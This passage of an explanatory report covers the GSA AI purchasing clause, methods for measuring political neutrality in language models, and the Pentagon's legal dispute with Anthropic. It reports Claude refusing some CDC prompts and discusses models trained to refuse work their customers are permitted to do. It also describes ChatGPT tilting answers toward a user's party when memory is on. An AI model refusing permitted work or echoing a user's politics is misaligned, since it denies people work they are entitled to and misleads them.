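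Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, told NOTUS that the companies complaining about ambiguity understood perfectly well what the contract meant. He suggested asking whether a model gives the same information as a textbook. This test works reasonably well for dates and chemical formulas, but it is much less useful for affirmative action or immigration, where textbooks disagree and their contents are a political issue. Thayer conceded that the government should look further into how to enforce neutrality.

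### What the government conceded

GSA backed down on most of the wording about ideology. The current clause requires contractors to use reasonable efforts to make a model prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty when a user asks for facts or analysis. GSA cut the list of principles, including the ban on embedding partisan judgments. It also set a single cap on decommissioning costs, so a contractor that loses a $2 million order over a violation would owe at most $500,000. The June draft left the cap blank, so bidders would not have known it until a contracting officer filled it in.

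The clause now also covers fewer contractors. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it applies when the government buys an LLM or a product in which one is a material feature, but not when a contractor only uses AI internally. But the main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause, and Wiley reports that the contractor must now use "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors, whereas the June draft required only "due diligence".

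GSA said it had incorporated stakeholder feedback, and some of the changes closely match what stakeholders requested. The Business Software Alliance had asked for a reasonable-efforts standard, and the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Google and OpenAI, had asked GSA to drop the requirement for unbiased AI. Industry pressure on the government is therefore the clearest documented case in this episode of pressure changing a text.

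GSA did not concede everything. It kept its right to run its own tests, including for "unsolicited ideological content", and expanded its right to suspend a model. Contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, as Will (2026) noted in *‘Hallelujah’*. The clause no longer lists those principles, so a contractor has to find them in the executive order.

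The title of that article is Tillipman's reaction to the removal of most references to the principles. She said the changes showed that the requirement was technically and contractually unworkable, but that there was a limit to what GSA could do while the order remained in force. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, worried that officials could label content they disliked as ideological and then refuse to work with the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still try to coerce a vendor, but that the shorter clause gave officials less room to do so.

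Anex-Ries's assessment seems right. An official can no longer cite a contractual ban on partisan judgments, and a company that has documented its efforts has a good defense against a claim for costs. The right to suspend a model at any time is the bigger remaining risk, because it may let an official press for a change without proving a violation. A vendor that expects suspension might make the change without being asked.

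The clause could change again. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations for a whole category of contracts before formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalog of standing contracts, on November 6, 2026. In late November, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described formal rulemaking as a future step. Rulemaking will include another round of public comment, giving both the administration and the industry a chance to seek changes to the wording.

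### How a contract term can reach everyone's model

A federal contract binds the company that signs it. A model developer that signs can change the specification itself, but a reseller or integrator has to persuade the developer to change it. Under the June draft, an integrator could show that it had been careful by passing the terms on to the developer or by getting a signed statement that the developer had complied. But the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said that major AI providers offer standard, non-negotiable terms and do not sign such statements for individual customers. A small integrator can switch to another model, but it has little power to get a specification rewritten.

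A developer that sells directly to the government can respond in several ways, most of which do not affect other customers. It can disclose its existing rules and change nothing, write a special system prompt for government users, adjust their filters, or train a separate government model. It can also amend its general specification and train the shared model to follow it, in which case consumers also get the behavior the government asked for.

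The choice depends partly on the source of the problem. If an agency dislikes how a model introduces political topics, a system prompt may be enough. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, makes objectivity a default that customers can override, so OpenAI or an agency could set a stricter rule for government users without changing the published text. But a prompt may not fix a slant that the model learned from its training data. Correcting that usually requires more training, and if the developer has only one model, all its users get the retrained version.

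GSA's three versions differ in how they treat a system's development. In March, GSA planned to test each system "as deployed and configured for government users". A developer could have passed those tests with a special configuration, although the draft also covered how the system was developed. The June version listed training data selection and fine-tuning among the places where a contractor must not introduce partisan judgments. The current clause also covers training, but only in connection with factual accuracy, which developers already have good reason to want for all their customers.

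Maintaining a separate government model also costs more than writing a special system prompt, because the developer has to train, test and update two models. Anex-Ries told NOTUS that developers who change a system for the government may not want to maintain a separate one for consumers. The Business Software Alliance raised a related concern in its comments on data ownership, warning that contractors might have to build special government versions and update them less often. Companies can therefore separate the two products, but the government might get an older model.

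This gives developers a reason to prefer one specification that satisfies everybody, but a separate government configuration becomes worthwhile if consumers would dislike the behavior the government prefers. Purchasing rules are therefore most likely to change the general specification when the change is small or popular. A controversial change is more likely to stay in a government system prompt that the public never sees.

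Disclosure requirements also put pressure on developers, though less directly. A developer that knows procurement officials may read its system prompt has a reason to remove any line that could annoy them, even one that complies with the rules. The public would probably not learn of the edit, because vendors provide these documents to agencies rather than the public, and GSA's March draft barred the government from releasing confidential material unless the law required it.

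The clause also gives the government early, and perhaps advance, notice of some amendments' effects. A contractor must report within seven days any material change that increases a model's bias, weakens its safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, or makes it less truthful. An amendment that substantially loosened a model's restrictions could trigger this duty, but one that added restrictions would do so only if it also increased bias or made the model perform worse.

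### Tracing an amendment to these rules

The order, the memorandum and the clause show what the government demanded, but not that any developer changed a specification because of it. That is hard to prove because the government's principles overlap with the developers' own rules. OpenAI made objectivity and expressing uncertainty defaults in May 2024, fourteen months before the order. The order may have given OpenAI another reason to keep those rules, but it cannot be why OpenAI adopted them.

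A developer's own statement that it changed a rule to qualify for federal contracts would be the best evidence. Developers have reasons not to make one, since it could alienate customers who dislike the administration and lead other governments to make their own demands. OpenAI's published process would also let it record such an amendment simply as a change in policy.

If a developer doesn't explain why it amended its specification, the content of the amendment is better evidence of the reason than its date. A new sentence about objectivity would prove little. It would be more suspicious if the developer deleted a rule on fairness toward protected groups, adopted GSA's phrase "unsolicited ideological content", or changed its treatment of DEI but not of similar topics. Testing the model before and after the amendment could show whether its answers had changed, and comparing the government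 and consumer versions would show whether the change also applied to consumers.

The period before October 2026 matters most because a cautious developer could have amended its specification then to protect future sales. Agencies had to start adding the principles to new contracts in December 2025, and from June the proposed GSA clause would have made contractors guarantee a neutrality that nobody had defined. A developer could now satisfy GSA's softened wording with rules that many developers would have written anyway, but an amendment made for the stricter draft would remain until the developer removed it.

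## What neutrality requires and how it is measured

Trump's order requires neutrality without explaining how to define or measure it, as Andrew Hall of Stanford's business school complained in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. Developers have had to choose their own definitions, and "neutral" has at least four meanings in this dispute. The table applies each meaning to a question about climate change.

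| Meaning of neutrality | What the model should do when a user asks whether humans are causing climate change | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| No expressed opinion | Describe the positions people hold and endorse none of them | Count the answers that take a side |
| Equal treatment | Help people who argue "yes" and people who argue "no" equally well | Compare the answers to mirrored requests |
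| Accuracy | Say yes, because the evidence supports it | Check the answers against the evidence |
| Perceived fairness | Answer in a way that people of all parties accept | Ask people from each party to rate the answers |

An answer stating that humans are warming the climate is accurate, but it also takes a side in a dispute between political parties, and some readers will call it biased. An answer that lists both positions without judging them expresses no opinion but misleads the user about the evidence.

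Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose one user wants an essay arguing that humans are responsible for climate change, and another wants an essay arguing that they are not. The model can make the essays equally convincing only by using weak or invented evidence for the false claim. If it adds a correction to the false essay alone, the reader gets accurate information, but the model appears to treat the two requests unequally.

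Truthfulness and neutrality rarely conflict when a question is about values. If a user asks whether the government should tax carbon, a model can decline to give an opinion, argue either side on request and still get the facts right. OpenAI's Model Spec relies on this distinction between factual and moral questions. But many political questions, such as whether a carbon tax would do more harm than good, involve both facts and values, and people also disagree about which questions the evidence has settled. The executive order requires both truthfulness and neutrality without ranking them.

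### Whether full neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, partly on philosophical grounds, that no model can be completely neutral. In their view, a moderate position between left and right is still political, and silence favors whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality depends on values such as tolerance and civility, which not every political view includes. Nobody can fully verify neutrality either, because an answer's consequences are uncertain and the intentions of the model's designers are hidden.

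They also argue on technical grounds that the human writing and ratings used to train models can carry political slants. Models' answers also vary, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a slanted reply.

This rules out a model with no standpoint at all, but some models can still be much less slanted than others. Fisher and colleagues agree, borrowing the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality is a matter of degree. They propose eight ways to approximate it:

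- In a single answer, a model can refuse, offer related information without answering directly, present every reasonable view, or take a side and label the bias.
- Over many answers, a developer can make the model treat all users alike, make it reflect each user's own politics, or document its biases.
- Across the whole market, users can choose between models with different slants.

Each approach to neutrality has a drawback. Refusing to answer is safe and easy to understand, but it could stop people from learning their rights. Presenting every reasonable view is more informative, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and giving weak ones equal space misleads readers. Treating all users alike has a simple formal definition, M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that model M should answer question x about the same way whether it has information K or information L about the user. A model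 that reflects each user's politics breaks this rule by design. A market of differently slanted models would become less varied if a government pushed every developer toward one standard.

Fisher and colleagues also tested four models. GPT-4o presented several reasonable views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, which is what the researchers wanted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same on 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, where they wanted a direct answer. Presenting several views can therefore count as a mistake, but only under a standard that someone has chosen. GPT-4o labeled all the answers, including its own. In a sample, human checkers agreed with only 75% of its labels, so its high score deserves some caution.

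### OpenAI's test of political bias

OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* on October 9, 2025, eleven weeks after Trump signed the order. The test has about 500 questions covering 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, with wording that ranges from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. On immigration, for example, the liberal extreme calls border policy racist militarization, while the conservative extreme describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't stopping it.

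OpenAI then used GPT-5 in its slower "thinking" mode to grade models' answers for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint on political grounds
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- emphasizing one side when the user had not asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing a political question without a valid reason under the Model Spec

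Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI reported worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older o3 model and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and said the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so a low nonzero score may reflect a strict rubric rather than a real slant.

The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones. When the models were biased, they usually stated opinions as their own, covered one side too heavily, or escalated the user's language; they rarely refused.

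OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. The rate among political responses could be much higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of those could be biased.

The test has other gaps. OpenAI focused on US English and left out web search, although ChatGPT often relies on it for current political questions. None of the five criteria directly measures accuracy, so a polite, balanced model could score well while getting its facts wrong. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (Edwards, 2025) argued that the paper doesn't match OpenAI's talk of objectivity. That criticism is fair, since two of the five criteria are about how the model responds to the user's own stance.

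OpenAI based the reference answers and the rubric on its own Model Spec, so the test measures how well a model follows the company's definition of objectivity. Amending the Spec could therefore change what counts as a good score, as it could in OpenAI's broader compliance tests.

### Anthropic's guidance and its paired prompts

Anthropic published its own test five weeks later, along with guidance on what it calls political even-handedness. Fortune (2025) set the announcement against the Trump administration's intensifying campaign against "woke AI". But according to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company had reported on political bias for each new model since February 2025 and had trained Claude on related character traits since early 2024. So the order cannot explain why Anthropic began this work, though it may help explain why the company publicized it that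 November.

Under the guidance, Claude should:

- avoid volunteering political opinions
- be accurate and comprehensive on any topic
- make the best case for most viewpoints when asked
- represent several perspectives where people lack a factual or moral consensus
- prefer neutral words to politically loaded ones
- engage respectfully with a range of views

Anthropic also wants Claude to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in terms that side would recognize and support. The guidance therefore touches on all four meanings of neutrality. Anthropic said its latest update to Claude's system prompt added instructions to follow this guidance, so the company changed Claude's instructions as well as stating its aims. Businesses that build on Claude can set different values within Anthropic's usage policy.

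Anthropic's test mostly measures equal treatment. It contains 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair approaching the same issue from opposing political sides. The tasks include writing essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model had answered both requests with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that defended one party's healthcare policy in three detailed paragraphs and the other's in a few bullet points would score badly.

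| Model | Even-handedness score | Tested with a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic considered the top four models similar. GPT-5's lower score is harder to interpret because the Claude models had a system prompt telling them to be even-handed and GPT-5 had none. Gemini came first without one, but Anthropic acknowledged that system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

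The company reported refusals and acknowledgment of opposing views separately. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and refused 5% of requests, while Grok 4 refused almost none. The two scores can conflict. A user who asks for a persuasive essay may not want counterarguments, so a higher acknowledgment score isn't always better.

Another problem with the test is that it grades a pair of responses on whether their evidence is similarly strong. That makes sense for gun control, but it makes little sense for a topic like climate change, where the evidence overwhelmingly favors one side. Anthropic's guidance asks for accuracy, but its three published scores don't measure it.

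### What outside researchers have found

Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer of Stanford asked the public instead. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, making 180,126 evaluations. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, respondents perceived a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models on 18 of the 30 questions.

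Such ratings are hard to dismiss as partisans objecting to facts, because the researchers chose topics that depend mostly on values, and many Democrats saw the slant too. A short instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans. Developers could therefore reduce at least some of the perceived slant with a system prompt.

Other researchers have tried to uncover models' underlying preferences. When asked, ChatGPT responds that it has no political views, but *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites several studies that found a left-leaning bias in its responses. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had models pretend to be US voters and answer 46 policy questions from a large national survey. Every model's answers fell on the Democratic side, and xAI's Grok models were the most conservative on average. But because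 the models were playing voters, the answers may reflect how models represent a typical voter more than how they would treat a real user.

Two studies before the November 2026 midterm elections show how much results depend on the method. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes a TechCrunch report on a test by the research studio Convovo. The test asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and forbade them to hedge. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI replied that the researchers had used a developer interface and that this does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

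In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 people in five states put election questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts, with its memory of past conversations switched on and off. ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote. But with memory on, its answers moved slightly toward the user's party, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. One Michigan Democrat got a balanced answer with memory off and a recommendation for the Democratic candidate with memory on.

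The results are compatible, though Princeton's are preliminary. A model can express no preference in ordinary use and still heavily favor one party when a user forces it to choose. OpenAI was right that tests through a developer interface are incomplete, but the Princeton team found a slant in the consumer product that those tests would miss. That slant also breaks the rule that a model should answer everyone in about the same way.

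American tests may not apply in countries such as Sweden, where the political middle is different. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers gave six models writing tasks on 107 political issues and analyzed about 148,000 texts. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models did not favor any single party and were often near the middle of Swedish politics, but that Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that chatbots in Spain mostly avoided recommending a party, though Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference.

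Other audits check accuracy and sources, which the developers' bias tests largely miss. A chatbot can phrase its answer neutrally and still pass on one party's material. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, examined 168 election answers from seven chatbots. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited partisan websites posing as local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

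### Developers grading their own models

A developer that tests its own models chooses the definition of bias, the questions, the grader and the settings, and then decides whether to publish. Any of these choices can favor its models without anyone cheating. OpenAI had GPT-5 grade its own answers, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic tried to answer this objection by repeating part of the grading with other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The biggest disagreement was over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

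Agreement between graders shows consistency, but two models can make the same mistakes. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam et al., 2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning and recognized 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Classifying articles is a different task from comparing paired answers, but the result is a good reason to include human graders from several parties.

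A better reply is to let outsiders run the test. Anthropic released its questions and grading instructions, while OpenAI's post gave sample questions and a simplified version of its instructions. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported that three outside organizations, including the Foundation for American Innovation, were helping to review how its models handle freedom of expression and political conversations. Two competitors outscored Claude in the first published results, which also counts slightly in Anthropic's favor. Still, an outsider who reruns the test can check Anthropic's results but not whether equal treatment was the right thing to measure. Anthropic warned that other measures might give quite different results.

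Anthropic has kept using the test. It reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model acknowledged opposing perspectives in 75.8% of its answers on Claude.ai, compared with 59.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, still using a Claude model as the grader, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and that refusals had fallen from 5.1% to 2.1%.

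OpenAI has been less forthcoming. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterms, calls the company a leader in political bias evaluations but refers readers to the previous year's test and gives no new scores.

Scores as high as 98.3% make it hard to tell good models apart. The questions have also been public since November 2025, so developers may have trained on them, deliberately or by accident. Outsiders can still use the questions to compare a model before and after an amendment if they keep the grader and settings fixed, but they can't safely compare scores from different Anthropic reports. The company warns that routine updates to the test have changed the results for older models.

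## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the law on government pressure

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that refused a government's demand. In the fall of 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two. The government then barred the company from federal work. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions about why the government had acted.

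### The demand and the refusal

Before the dispute, the Pentagon was a satisfied customer of Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, which had a looser usage policy than the one for ordinary customers. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

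The dispute began when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term permitting "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put similar "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two exceptions on different grounds. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. His objection to autonomous warfare is mainly about the product, so a better model could resolve it. A promise to obey the law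 would not resolve his objection to surveillance, because he is partly objecting to gaps in the law.

The Pentagon held that military decisions belong to the government. Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, later said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. If Michael's account is accurate, the Pentagon had a good reason to reject those terms, because a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a supplier's permission.

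Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the designation implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act implied that the government couldn't do without it.

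Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, which he called a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon the same day.

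### The commercial effects

In this part of US law, a supply chain risk is roughly a supplier that might sabotage or tamper with the government's technology. In March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that the government had never before given a domestic company this label. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts.

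Hegseth's ban on contractors was the broadest measure. The California court noted that it would have barred a company from military work for using Claude to run its customer service chatbot. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which was unrelated to defense. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

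These figures are mostly forecasts, because the California court suspended the measures on March 26. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the Trump administration then removed the labels covered by that case. The government later cited Anthropic's revenue growth in April and June as evidence that the designation had not damaged its reputation. Judge Rita Lin gave this little weight, since the injunction was in force during those months. But the injunction also makes it impossible to know how much business Anthropic would have lost without it.

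The second designation still threatened sales. After the appeals court upheld it in September, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that government contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A cautious contractor may drop Claude even from work that the designation doesn't cover.

### Usage policy and trained behavior

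The Pentagon's demand was about Anthropic's usage policy, not Claude's constitution. Lin found that the policy limited the military only by contract. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the Pentagon was using the model.

The distinction is less clear because Anthropic also trains its models to refuse some tasks. Suppose it had accepted "all lawful uses" and then trained the next version of Claude Gov to refuse to compile files on American citizens. The model would then refuse work that the contract permitted. This could be worse for the customer than a written ban, because the customer might discover the limit only when it needed the model.

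Something similar had already happened by accident in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or disliked the solution. But the incident shows why a government that wants unrestricted use is likely to care about training as well as contracts. GSA's draft purchasing clause of March 2026 was meant to cover both.

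The government's lawyers made trained behavior central to their case. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* reports that Eric Hamilton told Lin in March that the government worried Anthropic would "manipulate the software" if it objected to what the military was doing. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". The dispute had started over two contractual restrictions, but it was now about whether the government could trust a developer that gives its model values.

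### The California ruling

On August 27, 2026, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary speaker from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

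Lin found direct evidence of motive in the government's own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". In the government's only written analysis of the risk, Michael wrote that it had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with believing that Anthropic might sabotage the military.

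The government replied that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without being punished, and that the dispute began only when it rejected a contract term. Lin answered that Anthropic's restrictions were also years old and had not stopped the Pentagon from granting it a top-secret facility clearance. She concluded that officials had pursued a deal in private while punishing the company for arguing with them in public.

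She also rejected the government's technical case. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before approving, because it can't patch a model like ordinary software. The government offered no evidence against this account. It dropped its claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

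Lin also read the statute, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, as aimed at covert acts rather than open disagreement over a contract. She faulted officials for not giving Anthropic a chance to respond before punishing it, and for a record that contained no analysis of milder alternatives. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company.

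In her ruling, Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims about presidential power and did not decide whether the government had discriminated against the company's viewpoint. She also repeated that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked. On September 3 Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the other statute was still in force.

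### The appeals ruling

Three weeks later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The ruling rests on a statute that defines risk more broadly. The table compares the two rulings.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
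|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and one designation | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain |
| Whose conduct creates a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
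| Why the government acted | Largely because of Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair process | Denied | Provided |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on most claims | The government won |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, treated Anthropic's influence over its models as support for the designation. He noted that the company admits to encoding restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks, and that these restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once. He included Claude's constitution among those restrictions. He also cited a recent disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

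Under this reasoning, a behavior specification can count as evidence that its developer is a security risk. The majority's argument has some merit, because training a model to refuse gives the developer some control over what the customer can do with it. Testing before deployment may not catch every refusal, and a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. The statute also concerns risk, so the Pentagon did not have to prove that Anthropic had sabotaged anything.

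But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so this kind of control does not distinguish Anthropic from the vendors the Pentagon kept. The evidence specific to Anthropic looks weaker in Lin's account. The CDC had been using a commercial product, and Anthropic helped fix it. The disagreement over the operation came from an unnamed executive's comment to a software vendor. Anthropic took no action to stop the operation, and before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

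Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. In a passage quoted by Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he pointed out that Amodei had published a long article in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic rejected the term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's language, writing that such rhetoric is seldom a sound basis for judging whether an official act is lawful. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, Calvert (2026) had drawn the opposite lesson from Lin's ruling a week earlier and saw the posts as part of the problem.

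The breadth of the punishment is better evidence of the Pentagon's motive than its timing. Amodei rejected the contract term and criticized the Pentagon in the same public statement, so the timing fits either account. A department that objects to a contract term can stop buying the product without also stopping the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude, or a contractor from using it for unrelated work. Lin was reviewing those wider measures and the appeals court was not, so the two outcomes are easier to reconcile than the two accounts of motive.

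Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not rule on the free speech claim. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticized the majority's reading of the law, arguing that the judges relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress's own words indicated that the law addressed different threats.

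On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and the September ruling stands unless the full court takes the case. On November 20, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it probably would, because the circuit had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

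### How US law limits government pressure

The First Amendment restricts the government's power over private speech, but how much depends on what the government is doing. The government has the most freedom when it buys things. An agency can specify the product it wants and turn down a seller that won't provide it, and no company has a right to a contract.

A contractor still has some protection for its own speech. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a county ended its contract with a trash hauler who often criticized its commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation for their speech, but that judges must weigh that speech against the government's interests as a customer. The Court took this balancing test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a case about a teacher fired for writing to a newspaper. Lin held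 that the test did not apply to Anthropic's case, because officials who blacklist a company across the economy are no longer acting as customers. She added that the government would have lost under the test anyway.

The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions covers the terms of a government benefit rather than punishment for past speech. The government may not use money or contracts to control speech that it could not command directly. Such terms are hard to distinguish from those that simply define what the government is paying for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning projects on the condition that they not counsel patients about abortion, because the condition defined the funded program. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a rule that groups receiving money to fight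 HIV and AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule dictated what the groups had to profess as organizations.

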